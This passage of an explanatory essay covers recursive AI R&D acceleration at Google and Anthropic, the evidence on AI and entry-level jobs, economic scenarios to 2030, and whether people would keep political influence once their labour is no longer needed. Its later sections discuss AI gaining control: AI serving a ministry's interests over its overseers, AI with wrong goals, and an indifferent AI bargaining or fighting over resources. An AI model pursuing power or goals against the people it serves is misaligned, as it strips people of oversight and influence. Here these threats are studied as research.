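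*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes an argument that doesn't depend on λ being larger than β. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking that AI does is growing hundreds of times faster. As long as AI's share of research is tiny, its growth hardly affects total research effort. Suppose people supply 100 units of effort, growing by 4% a year, and AI supplies one unit, growing tenfold a year. Total effort rises by 13% in the first year, by 83% in the second, and more than fivefold in the third.

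The paper concludes that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If λ is 0.6, progressing ten times as fast takes about 46 times as much research effort, and more as ideas get harder to find. AI's research effort could grow that much within a few years if recent trends continued, but those trends depend on companies buying many more chips each year as well as on better software.

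### What better software can't speed up

AI can speed up research only as much as the slowest essential step allows. Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation group METR, considers a team that spends half its time writing code. If the other half is essential and AI can't help with it, the team can at most double its output, even if coding becomes instant and free. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the team gets 1.8 times as much done. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the limit rises if AI learns to help with the other half.

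Checking the code is one of the slow steps. Centrum.cz's *AI píše o třetinu víc kódu* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, which covered hundreds of software companies. After the companies adopted AI agents, they produced about 30% more code, but reviews of proposed changes took 49% longer on average. The number of tasks the companies finished didn't change significantly.

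The need for experiments is harder to overcome. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. Suppose research effort depends equally on the amount of thinking and the number of experiments, and λ is 0.6. If the supply of chips keeps the number of experiments fixed, the exponent on thinking is only 0.3. That is below a β of 0.5, so each doubling of efficiency takes 15% longer than the last, instead of 7% less time as it would without the limit. Better software could loosen the limit by reducing the computing each experiment needs, or by predicting which experiments aren't worth running.

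In other sciences, researchers also have to wait for cells to grow and materials to break. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the same unevenness, with mathematics and computer science advancing much faster than drug development and particle physics. i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, which summarises a Google DeepMind paper, says that chip factories could also slow the process, so that an early acceleration levels off.

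These obstacles make a sudden acceleration across all of technology less likely than one in software. They don't protect many jobs, because most office work doesn't require large experimental facilities or clinical trials.

### Google's measurements

AI already improves the software that trains its successors. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, Google's AlphaEvolve agent sped up one key component of the Gemini models by 23% in 2025. The effect on a full training run is much smaller. If that component took up 5% of the run, the run would finish about 1% sooner.

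Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the model of that name, found that AI had automated some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated it end to end. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but that staff left only 11.9% of code changes entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April.

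Google DeepMind also tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. That 30% increase in pace was not statistically significant, though the data don't rule out a modest speed-up. The company attributed Argon's unusually high score to more investment and computing power.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, sounded much more impressed in late November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. In Xataka's account of the same interview, he didn't explain how Google does this, and he also gave much of the credit to decisions made six or seven months earlier.

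Kavukcuoglu's remarks and the October report could both be right. AI can contribute a great deal to each new model without changing the overall trend, just as engineers have long used old computers to design new ones. Kavukcuoglu was also discussing three models besides Argon, and a company with competitors has reasons to advertise its progress. His boss, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai, was more cautious in October, saying the company was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

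### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

The best evidence of a large speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks investigating inside the company before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

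METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses that this figure is uncertain. Taken at face value, it means that without AI's help, Anthropic would still have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. Employees using the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers their estimate very weak evidence, but it could be consistent with a much smaller overall speed-up. If AI made half of a company's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the company would progress about 1.8 times as fast.

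The headline calls for caution because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may improve faster than on other work, and because the earlier growth rate may have been unusually low. METR's broader range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, so Google's statistically uncertain 30% would be at the bottom of it. A change in pace can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, around the time developers started training models to reason at length before answering.

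Outsiders can't check METR's explanation, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

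Even so, the result surprised well-informed people. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also notes that the acceleration is easier to see when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, which could help explain why outsiders missed it.

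### How close is the feedback loop?

An explosion requires the pace of research to keep rising as AI improves, so a company that doubles its pace once hasn't necessarily started one. People also still do essential parts of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but in only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says people remain central to its research.

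Better algorithms are a key driver of AI progress. Training efficiency triples each year, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, add another threefold gain each year. Gains of this size make it more plausible that software could keep improving quickly on a fixed number of chips. But many of these later improvements require more computing power each time a model runs, so a shortage of chips could still slow progress.

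The evidence therefore supports a real speed-up at at least one company, mostly from AI that assists people. It doesn't yet show whether λ is larger than β. If success rates on day-long research tasks keep climbing while the pace of progress stays the same, bottlenecks are probably offsetting the gains from AI. An explosion in software will look much more likely if both rise together for another year or two.

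### Why the pace matters

Even if machines will eventually do all the work that people do now, the pace matters because a slower change gives people more time to prepare. Someone who saves $5,000 a year would have $15,000, before any returns, if she lost her job after three years, and $100,000 if she lost it after 20. If she invested the $100,000, she could live partly on the profits of the machines that replaced her.

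Retraining takes time, however fast technology moves. If progress became ten times as fast, a student on a two-year course would graduate after 20 years' worth of change at today's pace, and the job she trained for might no longer exist.

The same problem affects new tasks, which keep labour in demand in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model because people do them first. Suppose a new kind of work takes people two years to learn and machines ten years to master. Someone who starts training at once gets eight years of work from it. If machines master it in three years, she gets one year, and if they need only two, she has no reason to train. New tasks could then appear faster than ever without creating many careers.

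Governments also work to fixed schedules. A president with a four-year term would have to deal with 40 years of technological change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce meetings of its advisers at least 15 days in advance. The meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, despite efforts to hurry.

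The paper compares a tenfold speed-up to a world in which technology advances normally but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

Fast progress also has great benefits. A woman with a disease that has no cure yet would rather have one in 2030 than in 2060, and AI advisers could help officials make good decisions more quickly. But parliaments still need time to debate laws, and voters need time to understand them. The case for slowing down is therefore strongest for technologies that replace people quickly and weakest for medicines, although the same general AI might produce both.

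### Losing the role of inventor

When machines took people's jobs in the past, other people still invented what came next. In Jones's account, growth depends on having more human minds. Once AI does research, Restrepo's model adds together the contributions of human and artificial scientists, just as it adds people and compute in production.

Suppose AI supplies 99% of research effort and all the human scientists retire. With β at 0.5 and λ at 1, technology ends up about 2% less advanced than if they had stayed. If technology improves by 20% a year, that is a delay of about six weeks. Restrepo writes that today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

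Research still needs people. At Google DeepMind, they choose the research directions, design the experiments and work out what has gone wrong in training. Choosing the direction could remain a human role longest, because it depends on what people want as well as on technical skill. A patients' charity, for example, already pays for research that its members couldn't do themselves.

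## How much work has AI displaced, and how much could it by 2030?

AI had displaced little work by mid-2026. US employment was still growing, even in the occupations where AI can do the most, but young people were finding it harder to get into those occupations. Economists' scenarios for 2030 range from almost no effect on jobs to unemployment of about 12%, and the data so far fit all of them.

### Fewer beginners in exposed jobs

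The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that handles payroll for more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by *exposure*, a rating of how much of the work a language model could help with or take over. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, while cleaning and manual labour are not.

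They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with people of the same age in the other three. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment fell about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the others. If each side had started with 1,000 young workers, the exposed side would now have 890 and the other 1,100. The study's headline figure is this 19% difference. Older workers show no comparable gap.

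The gap was 15% a year earlier. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* puts it at 13%, but that figure came from a different method, so the gap has widened less than the article suggests.

Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed work made up for most of the decline, so the 19% doesn't mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the less exposed ones, the age group's total employment would have grown by about 10%. Since this group is less than a tenth of the sample, the shortfall is roughly 1% of all jobs in it.

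Firms mostly shrank these roles by hiring fewer people. Young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, and their basic pay changed little compared with other people's. Surveys about job losses can easily miss the slowdown in hiring, because a graduate who was never hired has no lost job to report. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI.

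### Is AI the cause?

The best reason to suspect that AI has reduced young people's employment is that their employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but not in those where they work on tasks with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this by classifying occupations using Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude. It is hard to see why a general slump in hiring would affect only the first group.

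But exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. The table shows how much employment of young workers fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other possible causes.

| Adjustment | Relative fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
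| All three | 8.0 |

**Interest rates** rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) argues that the timing of the decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations doesn't fit AI. This is partly supported by the fact that these occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and has since fallen by 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom. The other 17 are harder to attribute to interest rates, since the decline continued after rates had stabilised and begun to come down.

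Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so if disrupted schooling during the pandemic made recent graduates less employable, the unadjusted figure overstates AI's effect. But AI may also hurt graduates because it has learned what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore give a range of 9 to 18 points. The 8 points that remain after all three adjustments are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

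The sample also has too many large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is similar in both sources, at more than 20 points. The sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration.

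Other researchers see a weak market for young workers in general. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened, but the Youth Unemployment Crisis Is Already* points out that hiring also slumped for teenagers' summer jobs, which include work AI can't do, such as lifeguarding. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* cites Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found that unemployment rose less in occupations exposed to AI than in others. But they used a much smaller survey, and unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking for work.

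AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some white-collar industries, but nobody can yet say by how much. Applying the 19% to the whole country would be a mistake.

### Signs of a wider transformation

If machines were starting to make labour unnecessary, this should eventually appear in national statistics. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 data series that should rise if AI were causing explosive growth. In its update of 1 July 2026, the lab rated them as follows.

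| Evidence | Series |
|---|---|
| None either way (6) | Growth in output, in output per hour, in productivity after allowing for capital, and in energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
| Mild (4) | Real interest rates; electricity generation; computing equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research |
| Strong (2) | Capital's share of national income; software and research as a share of business assets |

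A series is rated "mild" if it is higher than 80% of the values that ordinary fluctuations around its 2010 level would produce, and "strong" if it is higher than 95%. If the 12 series were independent and nothing unusual were happening, two or three would reach at least "mild" by chance.

Six did, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Both "strong" series were rising long before ChatGPT, and the lab's method deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. A break in productivity growth would be more convincing, but none has appeared. The lab itself sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

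In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas is more impressed by productivity figures that statisticians revised upwards in early 2026, and thinks AI's effect is beginning to show. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* offers another explanation. Tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is fairly low, and their departure raises average output per worker even if nobody becomes more productive.

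### Wide use, small results

About a quarter of US businesses now use AI, up from 18% in late 2025, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Oxford Economics' *US AI tracker* (2026) found that more than two thirds of firms with AI use it for only a few business functions. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

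AI should have had the most effect on programming, but two studies of that effect seem to disagree. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer did double, and the firm later reversed no larger a share of them than before. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

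Both results can be right, because slow steps, such as checking, limit software releases just as they limit AI research. If coding took 36% of the work behind a release, and AI made coding 2.8 times as fast but changed nothing else, the number of releases would rise by 30%.

### Why good AI need not mean fewer workers

Even when AI speeds up a whole job, the number of workers depends on how much more customers buy. Suppose a firm's ten designers make 100 websites a month. With AI, each site takes half as much work and costs half as much. The firm then needs six designers if customers order 120 sites a month, ten if they order 200, and 15 if they order 300.

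Demand for a single product often runs out. A restaurant, for example, needs only one website. Demand is less likely to run out for everything at once, so web designers who lose their jobs may find other work, though this will be harder if AI can do that work too.

AI can also take over most of one person's tasks and few of her boss's, whichever of them is cleverer.

### The Council of Economic Advisers

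Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017. Its staff of about 35 advised the president on the economy and wrote public reports. Furman (2026) estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* that about ten people with AI could now do most of that work.

He had also worked there as a junior under President Clinton, tracking data, drafting memos and helping with speeches. He thinks AI could do 95% of that job if senior economists directed it. The other 5% was travelling with the chairman, Joseph Stiglitz, and running errands such as finding him a new tie when he spilled something on the old one.

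AI could not have replaced Furman as chair, because he spent most of his time briefing the president, testifying to Congress and talking to other economists. The National Economic Council, also in the White House, hires people similar to those in his old office, but its staff run meetings and build coalitions to get policies passed. So Furman thinks its junior staff are probably safer from AI than some senior economists at his old office.

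This is one expert's judgment about work he did years ago, and many of his former colleagues disliked it. But he has recent experience building a system that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours. He also distinguishes what AI could replace from what it should replace. The council could keep all 35 people and produce far more analysis, although a president has limited time to read it.

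His example also helps explain how firms could stop hiring beginners while keeping everyone else. Furman says he wouldn't be the person he is today without his first job there. An office that gave all its junior work to AI would save money immediately, but in 20 years it might struggle to find anyone qualified to run it.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The most detailed recent projections are in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026. The institute belongs to Anthropic, an AI developer with a commercial interest in how powerful people expect AI to become. But the paper lists its assumptions, and anyone can change them in an online version of the model. The paper assigns no probabilities to its scenarios.

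The model divides workers into two groups. *Cognitive* workers, about 62% of the total, have management, professional, sales or office jobs. The model leaves out advances in robotics, so it assumes AI can't do everyone else's work. These are the assumptions for 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
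| **Share of all tasks done with AI** | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The substantial scenario shows how AI's abilities turn into wages, the labour share and unemployment.

1. **Productivity.** AI does 12% of tasks at much lower cost. Workers get 60% of national income, so the whole economy becomes about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 3% more productive, where 0.45 is the 57% gain expressed as a logarithm.
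2. **Wages.** If firms could get all the machines they wanted at the old price, workers would receive the whole gain and the average wage would rise by about 5.5%. But everyone wants computing power and equipment at once, so their owners can charge more, and wages rise by only about 2%.
3. **The labour share.** AI replaces workers on three quarters of the 12%, or 9% of tasks. New tasks give back a quarter of that, so workers lose about 6.75% of the tasks they used to be paid for. That takes the labour share from 60% of income to about 56%. Two smaller effects almost cancel out.
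4. **Unemployment.** Employers need fewer cognitive workers, but pay falls too slowly to keep them all employed. Some lose their jobs and look for other kinds of work, which takes time because an accountant can't become an electrician overnight.

The results for 2030 compare each scenario with an economy without AI.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National output | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
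| Growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive workers' wage | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, output is a third higher but workers' total income is almost the same as it would have been without AI. Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital.

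Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI and ran their answers through the model. The typical result was close to the substantial scenario, with 4.6% unemployment. The respondents were members of the public, who have no special knowledge of where AI will be in 2030.

### What drives the extreme case

Korinek and colleagues' starting values imply that AI did about 1.4% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026. To reach the extreme scenario's 30% by the start of 2030, that share would have to grow twentyfold in three and a half years.

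It also assumes AI creates no new tasks for people, whereas from 1987 to 2017 the US economy created about one new task for every two that machines took over. And it assumes displaced cognitive workers find it about four times as hard to move into other kinds of work as unemployed people normally do. These values are meant to describe an extreme and aren't estimated from data.

The unemployment figure depends heavily on how fast pay adjusts. If cognitive workers' pay fell at once to the level where everyone could find a job, it would be 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of these workers would be unemployed. If pay barely adjusted, 24% would be unemployed. The supply of machines matters just as much. If it grew more slowly than assumed, the average wage would end up 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher.

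Reality could also be worse than the extreme scenario. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that the model leaves out what happens when people who lose their income stop spending. The model also omits any feedback from AI research to AI's abilities.

Even so, the extreme scenario doesn't make people unnecessary. They still do 70% of tasks, and the wages of builders, carers and cooks rise by a third because their work is now relatively scarce. These results depend on leaving out robots. In Restrepo's long-run model, where machines can do physical work too, the labour share keeps falling towards zero.

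### Temporary displacement or lasting redundancy?

A fall in employment can look the same at first whether people are between jobs or no longer needed. Several later observations would help distinguish the two cases.

| What to watch | If displacement is temporary | If people are becoming unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates who couldn't find work in 2023–2026 | They catch up in employment and pay by their thirties | They stay behind |
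| The next upturn in hiring | Exposed occupations take on beginners again | Hiring recovers only in other occupations |
| Experienced workers | They keep their jobs | The employment gap spreads to older age groups |
| New kinds of work | People do it for years | Little appears, or machines soon take it over |
| Manual workers' pay | It rises as other work becomes cheaper | It falls once robots can do the same work |

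There is weak evidence that the employment gap is spreading to workers aged 26 to 30. In one version of the payroll sample, their employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 7% relative to the least exposed. In another version, the fall was about 5% and could easily have been due to chance.

The unemployment rate alone would be a poor guide to how much work AI has displaced. In the extreme scenario with flexible pay, almost every cognitive worker has a job because they have accepted much lower wages. Economists would also need to look at pay and the labour share to notice that cognitive work had lost much of its value.

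It may also take a while before we can tell from the data which scenario is happening. On the curves that Korinek and colleagues use, AI would do about 2% of tasks in mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 3% in the substantial one and 4.5% in the extreme one. Those figures are so close that we might not be able to tell them apart with a survey. By mid-2028 they would be about 3%, 5% and 12%, which should be much easier to distinguish.

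## Would people who are no longer needed keep their influence?

People who are no longer needed could keep their influence for as long as property, votes and laws still protected them. But they could no longer put pressure on governments and companies by refusing to work, fight or pay taxes. Researchers disagree about whether the remaining protections would last without that pressure. Some fear that everyone would lose control, while others expect a few owners and officials to keep it.

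Losing work, losing income and losing control are different things. A retired teacher has lost her work but still has a pension and a vote. If her pension fund fails, she loses her income but can still vote. Someone living comfortably under a dictator has an income but hardly any control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence over where civilisation is going. The loss is permanent only if they have no realistic way of getting that influence back.

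### A state that lives on AI taxes

A hypothetical democracy of ten million people produces $500 billion a year, of which workers earn $300 billion. The government collects $150 billion in taxes, $120 billion of it from people's pay and spending. Then AI takes over nearly all the work, and output grows to $2,000 billion. The government now collects $400 billion, $380 billion of it from a few AI companies, and pays every resident $20,000 a year.

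People may not feel powerless at first. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state have served people fairly well largely because all three depended on them, and that we underestimate how much this dependence matters because we have never seen what happens without it.

In the economy, AI replaces people as workers and increasingly as the ones who decide what to buy and build. A strike no longer stops production. The residents' payments add up to a tenth of output, so companies have less reason to care what residents want and more reason to serve each other. Young people may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which would make it harder to go back to relying on people. Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative disempowerment* when people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, and *absolute disempowerment* when AI outbids them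 for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

Culture has always needed people to pass it on. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful beliefs can get. That limit weakens if AI can write, recommend and pass on ideas by itself. An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, a moody personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and some of those models now take on the same personality with little prompting.

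People can lose influence over culture while still doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone before AI works independently. If a newspaper's journalists accept whatever their AI suggests, the newspaper may publish things none of them would have written and still beat its rivals because it is faster.

The state needs people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. In the example, residents' share of government revenue has fallen from 80% to 5%, so a tax strike would hardly matter. Police ordered to fire on a crowd might refuse, but a government using drones wouldn't have to worry about that. AI could also draft and interpret laws until citizens can't follow them without its help.

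Each change makes the others harder to resist. The AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and their chatbots can persuade residents that the companies pay too much tax. The residents might turn to the state for protection, but it already pays their income, so it has more power over them than they have over it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution solves the economic problem by relying more on the state just when the state needs its citizens less.

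### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a state that no longer needs its people's work to one funded by oil. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government gets most of its money from a resource instead of from taxing its people's work. The *resource curse* is the tendency of such countries to be poorer or less free than one would expect given their resources.

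AI could weaken a government's financial incentive to fund schools. Suppose a school programme costs $1 billion and raises its pupils' lifetime earnings by $5 billion. A government that taxes earnings at 30% gets $1.5 billion back, so the programme pays for itself. If AI does most of the work and the programme raises earnings by only $500 million, the government gets back $150 million. Spending the $1 billion on power lines for data centres might then bring in more revenue.

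Drago and Laine think the intelligence curse would be worse than the oil curse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and even an oil state needs people to run its ministries and army. But oil stays in the ground until someone pumps it, whereas an AI company has to keep investing to stay ahead of competitors. If competition drove the price of AI down to what it costs to run, governments might have much less profit to draw revenue from.

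The school example also leaves out elections. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners who will never pay it back, because pensioners vote. So the comparison depends on whether easy revenue makes governments stop answering to voters, a question political scientists have studied for decades.

### What oil does to democracy

The evidence for a resource curse looked weak in 2011. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* followed countries as far back as 1800 and found that they did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. Some of the results even suggested a blessing.

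Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the result depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships became democracies at almost the same rate whether or not they produced at least $100 of oil per person a year. After 1980, those that produced less than this became democracies more than twice as often as those that produced more. With the threshold at $500 per person, they did so five times as often.

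Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, and rulers could spend the money on lower taxes and favours for their supporters. If their explanation is right, oil harms democracy when the government controls the money. A state that collects AI profits to share them out would be in the same position.

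But oil doesn't affect every country in the same way. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared 12 countries that had oil shocks with weighted averages of similar countries that hadn't. In the long run, most became less democratic than the comparison suggested they would have been, but those that were already strongly democratic did not. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found signs of a curse only when they ignored the institutions each country had beforehand. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally changed politics in Guyana, which recently discovered a very large amount of it.

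Norway, the usual success story, had been a stable democracy with little corruption for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. A reader who commented on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, which has vast mineral wealth and widespread poverty, differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that institutions caused their different outcomes. The objection is fair. Masi and Ricciuti's comparison is better evidence, although it covers only 12 countries.

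Some scholars still doubt that there is a general political resource curse, but scholars agree more about dictatorships. Ross (2015) reviews hundreds of studies and finds robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, agree, though they see no consensus on the curse as a whole. On this evidence, AI wealth would be more likely to keep dictators in power than to bring down established democracies.

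That is only partly reassuring, because no oil state has ever been able to do without people. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, while the imaginary country gets 95% from AI companies. Fear of revolt also seems to affect how dictators treat their subjects. Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they feel threatened, but a ruler with automated surveillance and armed drones might not feel threatened.

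### Did armies and factories win the vote?

To support their argument, Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for taxes, labour and military service. A state that needed motivated soldiers and educated workers had reason to give them schools and rights. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, became democracies about two generations after their authoritarian governments began investing in education.

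Some well-known reforms fit this account. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after relying on millions of both during the First World War. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

But being needed has often not been enough to give people political influence. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet many Southern states kept them from voting until 1965. The Soviet Union depended on a huge army and workforce but never allowed a free election. Military service was not always necessary either, since women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without fighting for the country. People also had to organise and persuade others that they deserved a vote, though their usefulness probably made them harder to ignore.

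Keeping a right is also easier than winning one. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and no young man lost his vote as a result. This is encouraging, but the country still needed those men as workers and taxpayers. There is no historical example of a whole population becoming unnecessary in every role at once.

### Would owners stay in control?

Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. If humans no longer earn wages, the income goes to the people who own the machines. AI could invest their money for them, and if AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. He accepts that ordinary people might lose their influence this way. But he doesn't see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs, as long as AI does what they want.

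In an online exchange with Davidson, Kulveit said that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. The danger is greater for people who can't work. A pensioner who loses her pension can't earn the money back and may go hungry. Owning the old sources of wealth may not be enough to keep influence either. English landowners started the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position but still lost power to industrialists.

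Kulveit also doubts that people at the top would keep real power. Officials do many things in the British king's name, but he decides almost none of them. An AI that runs a ministry might similarly serve the ministry's interests instead of the minister's. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because British kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament fought a war against Charles I and executed him. Davidson asks why a minister with honest AI advisers wouldn't see what was happening and change the AI's instructions.

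Davidson guesses that all humans losing control while AI does as it is told is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. This disagreement about who would end up in charge is important, but it matters less to most residents of the imaginary country, who would lose their influence in both cases.

### Can law replace bargaining power?

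Law might protect people who are no longer needed, as it already protects children and the very old. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can tax automation and give the money to those who lose their jobs. It adds that such taxes might do less damage than taxes on people, who may work less when the government takes more of their pay.

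Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses bargaining theory to ask when such protection would last. In his model, people and an AI divide up the world's resources. If the AI cares nothing for people, it will leave them at least as well off as they were before AI only if

(1 − θ) + γ > x

Here 1 − θ is the share of its output the AI would lose without people's help, γ is the share people could make it lose in a conflict, and x is the share of resources people need to live as well as before.

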